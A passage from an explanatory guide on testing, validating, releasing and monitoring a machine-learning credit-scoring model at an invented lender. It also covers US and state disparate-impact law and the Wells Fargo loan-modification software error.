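The validator starts by rebuilding the model from its training data, which FinRegLab describes as a basic first step. With machine learning, this can fail if the developers cannot repeat the random choices made during training, or if an open-source program they used has since been updated.

She then reviews the model's conceptual soundness, that is, whether its data, inputs and method suit the intended use. If version 5 rates people earning €5,000 a month as riskier than those earning €3,000, she asks the developers whether that reflects how people repay or an oddity in the data.

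The next test uses loans made after those in the training data. FinRegLab calls this the gold standard for detecting overfitting, which happens when a model learns chance patterns in its training data. The lender trained version 5 on loans from 2018 to 2021 and tests it on loans from 2022. The lender can't use much newer loans because the model's PD covers the whole term, and a four-year loan made in 2024 could still default.

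Some banks also make developers build a simpler model for comparison. If each model had approved the same number of people in 2022, the default rate would have been 2.9% with logistic regression, 2.6% with version 4 and 2.4% with version 5. On 4,500 automatic approvals a month, version 5 would avoid nine more defaults than version 4. Replacing a defaulting loan of €5,500 with a good one is worth €3,465, so version 5 should earn the lender about €31,000 a month more. The estimate covers only people who got a loan, since nobody knows how the refused applicants would have repaid.

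A lender should not assume that its validators already do all this. De Palma, Di Maria and colleagues (2025) write in *Audit Program on Artificial Intelligence (AI)-driven Credit Risk Models* that banks' validation units have concentrated on the models regulators oversee most closely, and that their oversight of machine-learning credit models has been limited. They are auditors at UniCredit arguing for a larger role for auditors, and they cite no survey, but their account is plausible.

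### The US guidance on validation

The revised US guidance of April 2026 is the Federal Reserve's letter SR 26-2. It replaced the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, and SR 21-8, a 2021 statement on models that detect money laundering. The OCC, which regulates national banks, also used *Model Risk Management* (2026) to withdraw its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

The new text is aimed mainly at banks with over $30 billion in assets, up from $1 billion in the old text, according to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). Smaller banks are generally outside the guidance unless they have significant exposure to model risk, according to the FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026). The invented lender makes about €400 million of loans a year, so a US bank of its size would probably be far below the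 threshold. Such a bank might still fall within the exception if, like the lender, it relied on one complex model for almost all its lending.

Banks generally validate a model before first using it. The Federal Reserve accepts that a bank with an urgent need may use a model before validating it. The bank should then pay more attention to the model's limitations, tell the relevant people about them, and choose suitable controls, such as limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely.

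Suppose the credit bureau announces that in ten days it will stop supplying a field that version 4 needs. Version 5 doesn't use the field, but the validator is only halfway through checking it. The lender could let version 5 approve loans of up to €3,000 with a PD of 3% or less, refer all other applications, and end the arrangement after six weeks. Without an end date, the exception could easily become the normal way to release a model.

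The guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) because they are new and changing quickly. It would cover the lender's boosted-tree score but not a large language model that reads payslips. The Federal Reserve leaves the controls for such a tool to the bank's general risk management. The OCC says the regulators plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI.

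The gate is rule-based software, so it would be outside the new text's scope too. The 2011 version discussed in detail how to verify computer code and analyse overrides, but Orrick notes that these passages were removed. A US bank that wants to test its authority limits will find little help in the new text.

### Does a US bank have to test?

The guidance is not enforceable, so a bank does not break a rule merely by releasing an untested model. The FDIC is slightly more cautious than the Federal Reserve, saying only that non-compliance "alone" will not lead to supervisory criticism.

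A bank is still indirectly required to test, because supervisors can act on the consequences of not testing. If an untested program prints the wrong reasons on refusal notices, the bank breaches Regulation B and will have a weak defense if nobody checked the notices. A regulator can also order a particular bank to run tests, as the OCC did with Wells Fargo in 2021.

The invented lender will face firmer rules from December 2027, when the AI Act will require the developer of a high-risk system to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy and robustness. According to De Palma and colleagues, developers can do this assessment themselves in most cases. The lender would then still have to judge which tests are enough.

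### Eight control tests

The lender runs its control tests on a full copy of the system, with the same software and settings but invented applicants. Each test starts from an applicant who, like Marta, passes every check.

| Trigger | Expected result | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant asks for €10,000, then for €10,001 | The system sends the first contract and passes the second case to a senior officer | One contract in the outgoing mail; one case in the senior officer's queue |
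| The credit bureau sends nothing, then an empty file | The system holds the case and tries again | No score-based decision in the record; no refusal in the outgoing mail |
| Her bank transactions are 45 days old, then 46 | The system decides the first case and asks her to renew access in the second | The request on her screen; a new score after she renews |
| The bureau's file has her name and birth date but another address | The system holds the case for a trained officer | The case in that officer's queue; no decision |
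| A tester installs version 5 while the board's table names version 4 | The gate refers every case | No automatic decisions; both version numbers in each record |
| A tester switches off the record database just before a contract goes out | The gate holds the case | Empty outgoing mail; after the restart, one record and one result for each case |
| The operations manager stops refusals while 20 cases are in progress; a tester then makes the switch settings unreadable | Refusals stop and approvals continue; then all decisions stop | The times of the stop and the last refusal; all 20 cases accounted for |
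| A tester swaps two reason codes in the table that produces the notices | The nightly notice check finds the error and stops refusals | An alert showing both texts; no later refusals |

The nightly check prints notices for 50 invented applicants and compares them with texts the compliance team wrote by hand. Comparing a notice with its own decision record would not be enough, because a wrong code would appear in both.

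A test takes five steps:

1. The tester writes down the expected result before running anything, so that she can't talk herself into accepting whatever comes out.
2. She runs the ordinary application and confirms that the system approves it. A system that was broken and held every case would otherwise pass most of the tests in the table.
3. She changes one thing, such as the age of the bank transactions.
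4. She looks at what left the system. The gate's log may show "blocked" for a contract that the overnight job sent anyway.
5. She disables the safeguard and repeats the test, which should now fail. If it still passes, something else is stopping the case, and she has learned nothing about the safeguard.

She runs all eight by every route that can lead to a decision: the online form, the call-centre screen, the overnight job and the script for clearing backlogs. This makes 32 runs. The day before release, she also repeats the amount test on the live system, because its settings may differ from the copy's.

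### How many trials are enough?

The lender's payslip reader should send an officer every payslip that does not support the applicant's declared income, about 1,000 a month. Whether it does so depends on the layout, the print quality and the employer's abbreviations, so the lender tests the reader on a random sample of payslips.

Suppose the reader handles all 300 payslips in the sample correctly. The failure rate could still be above zero. To find the highest rate that fits the result reasonably well, the lender asks at what rate p a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

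(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1.0%

At the 95% upper bound of about 1%, the reader could still let through about ten of 1,000 such payslips a month. For a test with no failures, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 payslips. If one of the 300 fails, the bound rises to about 1.6%. After repairing the fault, the lender needs 300 new payslips, because the engineers have now seen the old ones.

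The calculation holds only if the trials are random and independent. Testing 300 payslips from one large employer provides little more evidence than testing one of them.

Random trials are a poor way to test a fixed rule. Suppose the board lets the system approve loans up to €10,000, but someone sets the limit at €10,100 by mistake. If the lender tries 300 random whole-euro amounts between €1,000 and €25,000, there is a 29% chance that none of them falls between €10,001 and €10,100, where the error shows. Or suppose the code only approves loans below €10,000. Then €10,000 is the only amount that gives the wrong result, and 300 random trials have about a 1% chance of including it. Yet 400 applicants a month might ask for exactly that amount, because people like round numbers. Two trials, at €10,000 and €10,001, would find both errors.

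Rules also have to work in combination. The system may approve a loan on its own only within five numerical limits, on the PD, the share of income that goes on instalments, the money left each month, the customer's total debt to the lender and the day's total approvals. Testing each limit with a value just inside it, exactly on it and just outside it gives 3⁵, or 243, combinations. The system should approve only the 32 in which no value is outside its limit. A computer can run all the combinations in a few minutes if the tester supplies the PD directly instead of searching for an applicant whose modelled PD is exactly 5%.

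### Replay, shadow running and staged release

These tests show whether the system handles chosen cases correctly, but not how the new version will affect ordinary applicants. To find that out, the lender first replays the last 30,000 applications, three months' worth, by running their stored inputs through version 5 and the current policy. The result changes for 1,100 people, and officers read 100 of those files to see whether the changes make sense.

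Replaying three months of applications would have exposed the model that scored everyone 20 points lower, because 4,500 referrals would have turned into refusals. But a replay compares the new version with the old one, so it can't reveal an error that both share.

Stored inputs are also more complete than live ones. Version 5 uses a bureau field that arrives a few seconds after the others. In a replay the field is always present, but in live use it might be missing from 4% of applications, so the gate would hold about 400 cases a month.

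Shadow running can reveal this. For four weeks, version 5 scores every live application alongside version 4. The lender records the decisions version 5 would have made but acts only on version 4. Version 5 runs under a login that can't send anything. It uses a copy of the bureau's reply, because a second search could appear on the applicant's credit file. Each morning the developers explain the differences between the two versions' results.

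A four-week shadow run will probably miss rare events. If the bureau has two outages a year, the run has only a 14% chance of including one, so a tester has to cause an outage deliberately.

Finally, the lender releases version 5 in stages. For the first week, version 5 decides a random 5% of applications, about 119, and may approve loans of up to €3,000 on its own. The share then rises to 25% for a week before the lender moves everyone over. If a fault that earlier tests missed gives one applicant in five a wrong refusal, it affects about 24 people in the first week instead of 476 under a full release. The lender assigns versions by applicant, so someone who applies again a day later gets the same version. The lender also rehearses going back to version 4, which has to stay installed. A staged release can't confirm the PDs, because defaults take months to appear.

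### The loan-modification error at Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo used software to decide which struggling US homeowners qualified for easier mortgage terms. Under a government programme that began in 2009, participating banks had to follow Treasury rules on whom to help. The CFPB found that from at least 2011 to April 2018, errors in the bank's formulas overstated the attorneys' fees in the calculation. As a result, some qualified borrowers did not get an offer.

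The bank noticed the problem in late 2013, reviewed it and concluded that it did not affect borrowers' chances. It tried to correct the fee calculation anyway, but found in March 2018 that the correction had not worked. According to the CFPB's 2022 order, about 3,200 mortgage accounts had wrong outcomes, including wrongful foreclosures, and compensation totaled about $77.2 million. The bank neither admitted nor denied the findings.

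The early counts were much lower. In November 2018 the bank said it had wrongly refused 870 customers, about 545 of whom had lost their homes to foreclosure (Fortune, 2018). A class action by people whose homes the bank had sold settled in October 2020, covering 505 borrowers. Shortly afterwards the bank identified another 741, for a total of 1,246, according to *Hernandez v. Wells Fargo Bank, N.A.* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2022). One plaintiff, Alicia Hernandez, lost her New Jersey condominium in 2015. Three years later she received a letter about a miscalculation and a cheque for about $15,000.

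The programme capped the attorneys' fees that a bank could count. The plaintiffs alleged that the software mistakenly added the cap to the fees the borrower had incurred, instead of applying it as a maximum. The court approved settlements and did not rule on whether this was the cause.

### Which test would have caught it?

If the plaintiffs were right, a tester would have found the error by working out one case by hand and comparing her fee figure with the software's. For example, if the fees were $1,500 and the cap was $2,500 (invented figures), the calculation should use $1,500, but the software would use $4,000.

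A reviewer who checks only final decisions might miss an error in the inputs, because most wrong inputs don't change the result. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes an error at Wells Fargo in which a decision tool miscalculated escrow (money set aside for costs such as property tax) on 76,720 accounts. The error led to about 184 wrong refusals, or 0.24% of those accounts. A reviewer who checked only the decisions on 300 of the accounts, chosen at random, would have had roughly an even chance of finding at least one wrong refusal. If she had checked the escrow figures, she would have found the error on the first account.

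Validating a default model would not have caught the fault, which was in a formula. Replaying old cases through a new version with the same formula would have shown no difference. The totals might not have looked odd, because 3,200 accounts over more than seven years is about 36 a month, which is few for a very large bank.

The failed repair is harder to excuse because, after changing the formula, the bank could have rerun the cases that revealed the problem and compared the fees with the correct ones. It could also have tested its view that no borrower had suffered by recalculating past refusals with the correct fees and counting how many became offers. The CFPB gives no details of the 2013 review, so the bank may have tried something like this and done it badly. In *Ryder et al v. Wells Fargo* (2021), borrowers alleged that the bank had not adequately tested and audited the software.

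In 2021 the OCC fined Wells Fargo $250 million for wider weaknesses in its help for struggling mortgage customers and for violating an earlier order (OCC, 2021). A separate OCC order required the bank to analyse the risk of error before changing its decision tools, and to test afterwards whether each change had worked as intended. It also required independent testing of whether the decisions were accurate. The OCC ended the order in March 2025, according to Wells Fargo (2025).

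### What testing costs

Validating version 5 takes six weeks, the control tests and replay take one, the shadow run takes four and the staged release takes two. Done in sequence, these steps take 13 weeks. Each week of delay costs about €7,200 in defaults that version 5 would have avoided, or €94,000 in all. If the control tests, replay and shadow run take place during validation, the release takes eight weeks and the delay costs €58,000. Staff time adds €45,000, for a total of €103,000.

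The mismatched cut-off cost the lender about €127,000 a month. If a fault of that size would go unnoticed for four months, testing pays for itself when the chance of such a fault is above about 20%. That is a high chance for one release, so a manager who considered only the lender's money could reasonably argue for less testing. But the calculation leaves out the 1,500 people a month who would be refused credit by mistake, and the fault may last longer than four months, since the errors at Commonwealth Bank and Wells Fargo lasted for years.

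A replay costs €2,000 and takes two days, and it would have found the mismatched cut-off by itself. Most of the control tests are scripts that the lender can rerun for almost nothing. Shadow running is harder to justify because it takes four weeks and mainly finds problems with live data, so the lender requires it only for a new model, a new data source or new feature code. The lender runs the scripted tests after every change because Equifax's wrong scores also followed a code change on one server.

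Problems found late in validation cause some of the worst delays. FinRegLab reports that developers face major rework if a validator rejects the choice of data after they have finished. Many banks therefore let validators comment on the main design choices during development. A validator who approved the design at that stage may be reluctant to find fault with it later, so the lender gives the final review to a colleague who took no part in the earlier discussions.

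### The release criteria

The lender sets its pass marks before it sees any results. Otherwise, a team that has worked on version 5 for a year will find reasons to accept a 1.6% failure rate.

Software can apply some of the criteria. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues, 2026) describes five checks for a credit-scoring model, written as code. Each has a threshold and an instruction to log a failure, give a warning or halt the process. In a test on a public set of 1,000 past borrowers, the model's accuracy was 79.5%, above the 70% minimum, but the training data failed a comparison of age groups, which would have halted training in the strictest mode.

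The lead author works for a company that develops such software, and the checks cover the data and the model, not safeguards like the gate. One result shows why a person should read the output. A comparison of men and women passed with a ratio of 0.818 against a threshold of 0.80, but the paper's breakdown by group gives 0.787, which would have failed. The figures may come from different subsets of the data, but an owner who saw only "pass" would not know there was a discrepancy to investigate.

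Ilse Brandt signs the following page for version 5. Its figures are invented.

| Criterion | Result | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| The validator finds the model fit for unsecured loans of €1,000 to €25,000 | Fit, except for applicants with under 12 months of credit history, on whom the system only recommends | Yes |
| All control tests pass by every route, and fail when a tester disables the safeguard | 32 of 32 | Yes |
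| All combinations of the approval limits give the right result | 243 of 243 | Yes |
| A person has worked out 40 cases by hand, and every intermediate figure matches | 40 of 40, after the engineers corrected a rounding error and reran all of them | Yes |
| The developers can explain the changes in a replay of 30,000 applications | 1,100 changed results; officers read 100 and questioned none | Yes |
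| Four weeks of shadow running leave no unexplained differences | The late bureau field caused 380 holds; the system now waits for it, and a further week brought none | Yes |
| The 95% upper bound on payslip-reader failures is no more than 1% | One failure in 300, so about 1.6% | No |
| Operations can return to version 4 within 15 minutes | Nine minutes in rehearsal | Yes |
| Compliance accepts the comparison of results between groups of applicants | Accepted | Yes |
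| The board has signed an authority table that names version 5 | Signed | Yes |
| **Owner's decision** | Release to 5% of applicants, with automatic approvals of up to €3,000. An officer reads every payslip until the reader passes on 300 new ones. | |
| **Signed** | Ilse Brandt, owner | |

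## Testing for discrimination before release

The release page for version 5 records that compliance accepted the comparison of results between groups of applicants. Compliance had rejected the first draft of the model. That draft predicted defaults slightly better than the released version, but it approved 48% of applicants under 30 and 60% of older ones, even though it was not given applicants' ages. The lender and all its figures are invented.

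### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means deciding a case by a protected trait, such as race or sex, or by something the lender deliberately uses in its place. A lender does this if it sets a higher cut-off for women than for men, or refuses applicants from a postcode because of who lives there. Disparate impact is the unequal effect of a neutral rule. Where the law recognises disparate impact, even an unintended effect is unlawful if the lender lacks a good enough reason for the rule or could have met its need in a less harmful way.

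Compliance looks for disparate treatment in the model's design, whereas disparate impact shows only in the results. To find disparate treatment, Compliance checks that no protected trait is among the inputs, then asks the developers why they included each doubtful input. One developer might include the postcode because it predicts defaults and another might include it to keep certain people out, but their code would look the same. The lender therefore records the reason for each input when someone first proposes it.

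### How a model that never sees age can favour older people

The draft treats a short credit history as a sign of risk. It approves 64% of applicants with at least four years of history and 24% of those with less, whatever their age. But 40% of applicants under 30 have a short history, compared with 10% of older applicants:

under 30: 0.6 × 64% + 0.4 × 24% = 48%

30 and over: 0.9 × 64% + 0.1 × 24% = 60%

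Two people with equally long credit histories have the same chance of a loan, but the groups' approval rates differ by 12 percentage points. Removing history length from the model might not help much, because the number of past loans, the age of the oldest card and the time at one address contain much of the same information, and a model with several hundred trees can combine them.

### The approval ratio

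The approval ratio is the approval rate of the group that does worse, divided by the rate of the group that does better:

48% / 60% = 0.80

An approval ratio of 0.80 means that if equal numbers of younger and older people apply, 80 younger applicants get a loan for every 100 older ones. A ratio below 0.80 is a common warning sign, borrowed from US guidelines on hiring. This threshold is a rule of thumb, and a lender with a ratio of 0.81 may still have a discrimination problem.

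A ratio below 1 can arise by chance. With 2,000 younger and 8,000 older applicants a month, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.76 to 0.84, so chance is unlikely to explain this gap. With 100 applicants in each group, the interval would run from 0.62 to 1.04, which includes 1, so chance could explain it.

The ratio of approval rates can also obscure a difference in refusals. If a lender approves 90% of one group and 95% of another, the ratio is about 0.95, but the lender refuses the first group twice as often. A lender could also approve both groups equally often but charge one of them more, so compliance compares interest rates and credit limits too. Its tests include the officers' decisions, because reviewers can add their own bias.

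To calculate the ratio, the lender needs data on the traits it keeps from the model. It has dates of birth from the identity check, and stores them for this purpose in a file that only compliance can read. Race is harder, because a lender that doesn't record it must estimate it, for example from surnames and neighbourhoods. Errors in the estimate hide part of the gap in approval rates. If 20% of the people placed in each group belong to the other, true approval rates of 48% and 60% appear as 50.4% and 57.6%, and the ratio rises from 0.8 to 0.875.

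Even an exact ratio does not show what caused the gap. Younger applicants may default more often, the model may misjudge them, or an advertisement may have attracted unusually risky young applicants.

### Equal approval rates or equal error rates

A lender could aim to approve the same share of each group, or to make mistakes equally often in each. If the groups repay at different rates, it generally can't do both. Let g be the share of a group that would repay, a the share of those people whom the lender approves, and b the share of future defaulters whom it approves. Then

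approval rate = g × a + (1 − g) × b

Suppose a is 70% and b is 20% in both groups, but 90% of older applicants would repay and only 80% of younger ones:

30 and over: 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 20% = 65%

under 30: 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%

The gap equals the difference in g times the difference between a and b, here 0.1 × 50 percentage points. It disappears only if both groups repay equally often or the model can't tell good borrowers from bad ones. If the lender closes the gap in any other way, a or b will differ between the groups, so a reliable borrower's or a future defaulter's chance of a loan will depend on her group.

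There is a case for equal approval rates across groups and a case for equal error rates. Someone who would repay has good reason to care most about the approval rate among people who would repay, which equal error rates would make the same for each group. Equal approval rates might put more young people into debts they can't repay. But equal error rates take as given the share of each group that would repay, and that share may reflect past disadvantage, since people whom lenders charge more find it harder to repay. The lender also can't measure error rates properly, because it never learns how the people it refused would have repaid. Disparate-impact law doesn't require either kind of equality. The legal test is whether the gap between groups has a sufficient reason and whether another method would produce a smaller one.

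### Looking for a less discriminatory alternative

A less discriminatory alternative is another model or policy that serves the lender's purpose with a smaller gap between groups. Quite different models can predict defaults almost equally well, so a lender can often choose among them.

The developers trained four candidate models on the same loans. They set each model's cut-off so that the lender would approve 5,760 applicants a month in total, because approving fewer people would by itself reduce defaults.

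| Candidate | Default rate on automatic approvals | Approved, under 30 | Approved, 30 and over | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 2.38% | 48% | 60% | 0.80 |
| Draft without length of credit history | 2.60% | 50% | 59.5% | 0.84 |
| Draft that treats all histories over two years alike | 2.40% | 53% | 58.75% | 0.90 |
| The same, trained to reduce the age gap further | 2.65% | 56% | 58% | 0.97 |

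The first two years of history predict a lot, and the rest mostly reflects age. The third candidate therefore does better than the second on both counts, and the lender released it as version 5. Compared with the draft, it leads to about one more default a month on 4,500 automatic approvals, which costs roughly €3,100. It also gives loans to another 100 younger applicants. The fourth candidate would have approved 60 more, at a further cost of about €39,000 a month. The lender judged this too expensive and recorded its reasons.

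This comparison could be misleading because the default rates again cover only people who got loans. Also, if developers try enough candidate models, one will have a good ratio by luck, so Compliance measured the selected model again on applications that were not used in the search.

The lender could have reached a ratio of 1.00 by giving younger applicants a lower cut-off, but it would then have been using age to decide applications. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) allows a statistically sound scoring system to use age, but a separate cut-off for each sex or race would be disparate treatment.

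### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The amount of this testing a US lender needs depends on where it lends. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids discrimination in credit on grounds including race, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age. From 1977, Regulation B, which implements the act, stated that Congress had intended lenders to be liable for disparate impact (the "effects test").

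The CFPB's final rule of 22 April, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), replaced this with a statement that the Act does not provide for a disparate-impact test. Under the new official commentary, a neutral criterion is unlawful only if it works as a proxy for a protected trait and was designed or applied "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" based on that trait. The rule follows an April 2025 executive order directing federal agencies to stop relying on disparate impact (Jaworski and Bernstein, 2026, *N.J. Attorney General Preserves Disparate Impact Theory of Lending Discrimination for Borrowers*).

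The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, also said in a policy statement of 7 August 2026 that it would not pursue claims based on disparate impact or "unfair discrimination", according to Legal 500's *Consumer Finance Regulatory And Litigation News And Trends* (2026). The FTC modified some obligations in existing cases as well. The CFPB now concentrates its enforcement on intentional discrimination with identifiable victims.

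On 27 May, the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil-rights group, filed the earlier of the two suits against the CFPB's rule with the advocacy group Rise Economy and two companies, BLDS and SolasAI, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Consumer Advocacy Groups and Other Plaintiffs Challenge CFPB's Regulation B Subpart A* (2026). The companies work in fair-lending compliance, so they presumably also have a commercial interest.

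The plaintiffs say that the rule contradicts the Act, that the CFPB allowed too little time for comments and answered them inadequately, and that its acting director lacked the authority to issue the rule. They later amended the complaint to add another challenge to the rulemaking process, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr. Both sides have agreed to seek a judgment without a trial, Consumer Finance Monitor reports.

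### What the statute says

The CFPB's main argument rests on the wording of ECOA, which forbids a lender to discriminate "on the basis of" a protected trait. The CFPB reads that phrase as referring to motive. The Fair Housing Act also forbids anyone to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race, and ECOA has no similar phrase. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court read those words as referring to consequences and allowed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. The Federal Reserve Board, which wrote the original Regulation B, relied only on committee reports for the effects test, and the CFPB gives a statute's text more weight than such reports.

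The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, answers in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that the Supreme Court used the phrase "on the basis of" in *Griggs*, the 1971 employment case that established disparate impact. A 1976 Senate report said that courts and agencies could look at the effects of a lender's practices, and cited *Griggs* as a guide. Congress has since amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act several times without removing the effects test.

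Opponents also note that the Act's punitive damages provision requires courts to consider how far a violation was intentional. They argue that this requirement would make little sense if every violation had to be intentional. The CFPB replies that the requirement may refer to degrees of intent, such as recklessness.

Another section of the Fair Housing Act, on home loans, is probably the most difficult point for the CFPB. It prohibits discrimination "because of" race and other traits without mentioning effects, yet the Supreme Court held in *Inclusive Communities* that it allows disparate-impact claims. The CFPB replies that neighbouring provisions explain this. One of them exempts appraisers who consider neutral factors, which would be pointless if neutral factors could never lead to liability. ECOA has no such exemption. This distinction is reasonable, but the Court said so little about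 the section that a judge could also conclude that a statute can allow disparate-impact claims without mentioning effects.

The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA allows disparate-impact claims. By the CFPB's count, two appeals courts have accepted such claims with little analysis, one of them in a decision later vacated on other grounds, and two have assumed without deciding that the claims exist. Courts do not have to adopt the CFPB's reading, so a private plaintiff can still ask a court to allow the claim.

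### The constitutional concern

The CFPB also argues that lenders who fear disparate-impact liability will monitor their results by race and adjust their rules until the results are equal. They would then treat individuals differently because of race, which the CFPB believes the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause forbids. It says its reading of ECOA avoids this problem, but it does not declare disparate-impact liability unconstitutional.

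Opponents reply that the Supreme Court has accepted disparate-impact claims under several laws, and that the CFPB gave no examples of lenders balancing their results in this way. They add that applicants for credit do not compete for a fixed number of places. Applicants to the hypothetical lender did compete, because it held total approvals constant, so 100 more loans to younger people meant 100 fewer to older people. The lender considered age when choosing the model, though it did not use anyone's age in individual decisions.

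If the trait had been race, a US lender might worry about the new commentary, because a strict reader could say that choosing a model to raise one group's approvals meant designing its criteria with the intention of advantaging that group. Lenders asked the CFPB to confirm that they may still estimate their applicants' demographic make-up to check their results, but the CFPB declined to add this to the rule. A lender's best protection is probably a record showing that the chosen model serves its business purpose and that no decision uses the trait.

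Critics also say that automated models make disparate-impact law more necessary, because intent is hard to prove. The CFPB answers that liability under that law burdens AI developers and could hold back models that expand access to credit. But the draft's 12-point gap would have passed a test of intent alone, because nobody at the hypothetical lender intended it.

### Illinois, New Jersey and Colorado

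Some states are moving in the opposite direction. Illinois's Civil Rights Safeguard Act, signed on 31 July 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Orrick's *Illinois expands state disparate-impact liability to lending and credit decisions* (2026), the Act prohibits lending criteria with a discriminatory effect unless they are necessary for a substantial, legitimate and nondiscriminatory interest and no other practice could serve that interest.

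Consumer Finance Monitor's *Illinois Enacts Disparate Impact Standard for Credit Decisions* (2026) explains that in Illinois credit cases the lender has to prove that no less discriminatory alternative exists. In the state's employment cases, the plaintiff has to prove that there is one. The credit provisions don't say that the alternative must be reasonable or cost-effective, so a plaintiff could point to the fourth candidate, with a ratio of 0.97. The lender would answer that a model costing €39,000 more a month does not serve its interest in avoiding defaults, but no court has ruled on how much extra cost is enough to reject an alternative.

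It is also unclear which lenders the law covers. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, the state's Human Rights Act does not define "financial institution", but the text in Justia's *2018 Illinois Compiled Statutes* (2018) defines it as a bank, credit union, insurer, mortgage banking company or savings and loan association. If that definition still applies, an online lender without a bank charter could argue that the law does not cover it.

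New Jersey's disparate impact rules took effect on 15 December 2025 and cover lending (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *New Jersey Adopts Disparate Impact Rules Under LAD With Broad Reach*, 2025). The state says they codify existing law and create no new liability. The Mortgage Bankers Association sued on 3 September 2026, arguing that the rules push lenders to consider race and so violate the Equal Protection Clause, according to Pacific Legal Foundation (2026), a legal group that supports the challenge. The challengers say New Jersey dropped the limits set in *Inclusive Communities*, under which a plaintiff must prove that a specific policy caused the disparity, the business must have a fair chance to defend a legitimate practice, and any remedy must be race-neutral.

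Ballard Spahr reports that Colorado had published draft regulations on automated decision-making technology by late September 2026. A lender there should wait for the final text before it decides on its discrimination tests.

### Testing for a lender active in several states

| Law | What the lender has to test | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ECOA and Regulation B | Whether the system uses a protected trait or an intended proxy | Amended text in effect since 21 July 2026; two suits pending |
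| Fair Housing Act | Unequal effects as well, for home loans and loans to improve or maintain a home | The 2015 Supreme Court ruling stands; the housing department has proposed repealing its own rule |
| Illinois | Unequal effects, and whether a less discriminatory alternative exists | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| New Jersey | Unequal effects | In effect since 15 December 2025; suit filed in September 2026 |
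| New York | Unequal effects | Regulator reminded lenders of this in April 2026 |
| Colorado | Depends on the final regulations | Draft published |

Attorneys general from 14 states have issued joint guidance that disparate-impact protections remain enforceable, and they recommend checking machine-learning tools for discriminatory results, according to Legal 500. NCLC says the Fair Housing Act covers loans used to improve or maintain a home, so it might apply even to a lender that makes no mortgages but offers unsecured loans for new kitchens.

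A lender that uses one model everywhere therefore has to test for unequal effects even if most of its customers live in states without such a rule. It should also calculate the ratio for each state. A model with a national ratio of 0.90 might have a ratio of 0.78 in Illinois, where the applicants are different.

The protected characteristics vary too. Illinois's list includes military status and reproductive health decisions, according to LexBlog's *Illinois Prohibits Disparate Impact Discrimination* (2026). A lender has no data on many of these characteristics and shouldn't start collecting it for a test. It can still exclude inputs that might reveal them, as the invented lender does with payments to a clinic.

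In Illinois, plaintiffs can challenge whole groups of practices, so the lender has to test the score together with the cut-offs, the fraud checks and the rule that instalments may not exceed 35% of income. For each gap, it should keep a record of the alternatives it tried and why it rejected them. These records could also help a plaintiff, since the table of candidates shows that the lender knew of a model with a smaller gap. But a lender that never searched would find it very hard to prove that no such model existed.

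## Monitoring the system and withdrawing its authority

By February 2027, version 5 decides every application. The lender tested it on loans from 2022, so nobody yet knows how well it estimates the risk of current applicants. The lender and all figures about it are invented.

### Late outcomes and missing outcomes

The model's PD covers the whole term of a loan. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) notes that a lender can compare predicted with actual defaults only once the outcome period is over. If the system approves 4,500 loans in February with an average PD of 2.4%, the lender should expect about 108 defaults, but it can't finish counting them until the last four-year loans end in 2031. By then the system will have made more than 200,000 further loans.

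The lender never learns whether refused applicants would have repaid. If version 5 wrongly treats self-employed joiners as bad risks, it refuses them, and there are no repayments that could prove the model wrong. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem, because earlier decisions select which cases get an outcome, or label. Cases without an outcome can far outnumber those with one. In the 2012 data of LendingClub, a US online lender, *Hidden Tails* (2026) counts 53,367 loans with a known result and 337,277 rejected applications without one.

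A lender that tests a model only on accepted loans gets too favourable a result, because those borrowers are safer than applicants as a whole. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect at Monedo, which made small loans in Spain. Monedo had approved 1,967 applications at random, including some it would normally have refused. Of the randomly approved borrowers, 66% fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of those accepted in the usual way.

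### Early arrears as a substitute

The lender can get an earlier sign of defaults by counting borrowers who fall 30 days behind within four months. Suppose 90 of February's 4,500 borrowers do so, and 45 of them eventually default. The early count identifies 45 of the 108 borrowers who will default, and half of its warnings are false. It misses borrowers who default only after losing their jobs in the third year.

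The count can also change for reasons unrelated to risk. If the lender moves the payment date from the 1st of the month to the 25th, when many borrowers have little money left, early arrears might rise to 130 even though the same people would eventually repay.

A stable count also gives only limited reassurance. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) found no sign of a large change in the relationship between inputs and a substitute outcome, but concluded that its checks can't rule out a smaller one. The inputs predicted the outcome only weakly, which makes a change harder to detect.

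### Guessing how refused applicants would have repaid

Reject inference means estimating outcomes for refused applicants and adding them to the data. In parceling, one version of this, the lender sorts refused applicants into score bands and assumes a default rate for each, perhaps 1.3 times the rate among accepted borrowers with similar scores. The lender chooses the 1.3 by judgement and can't confirm it from its own data.

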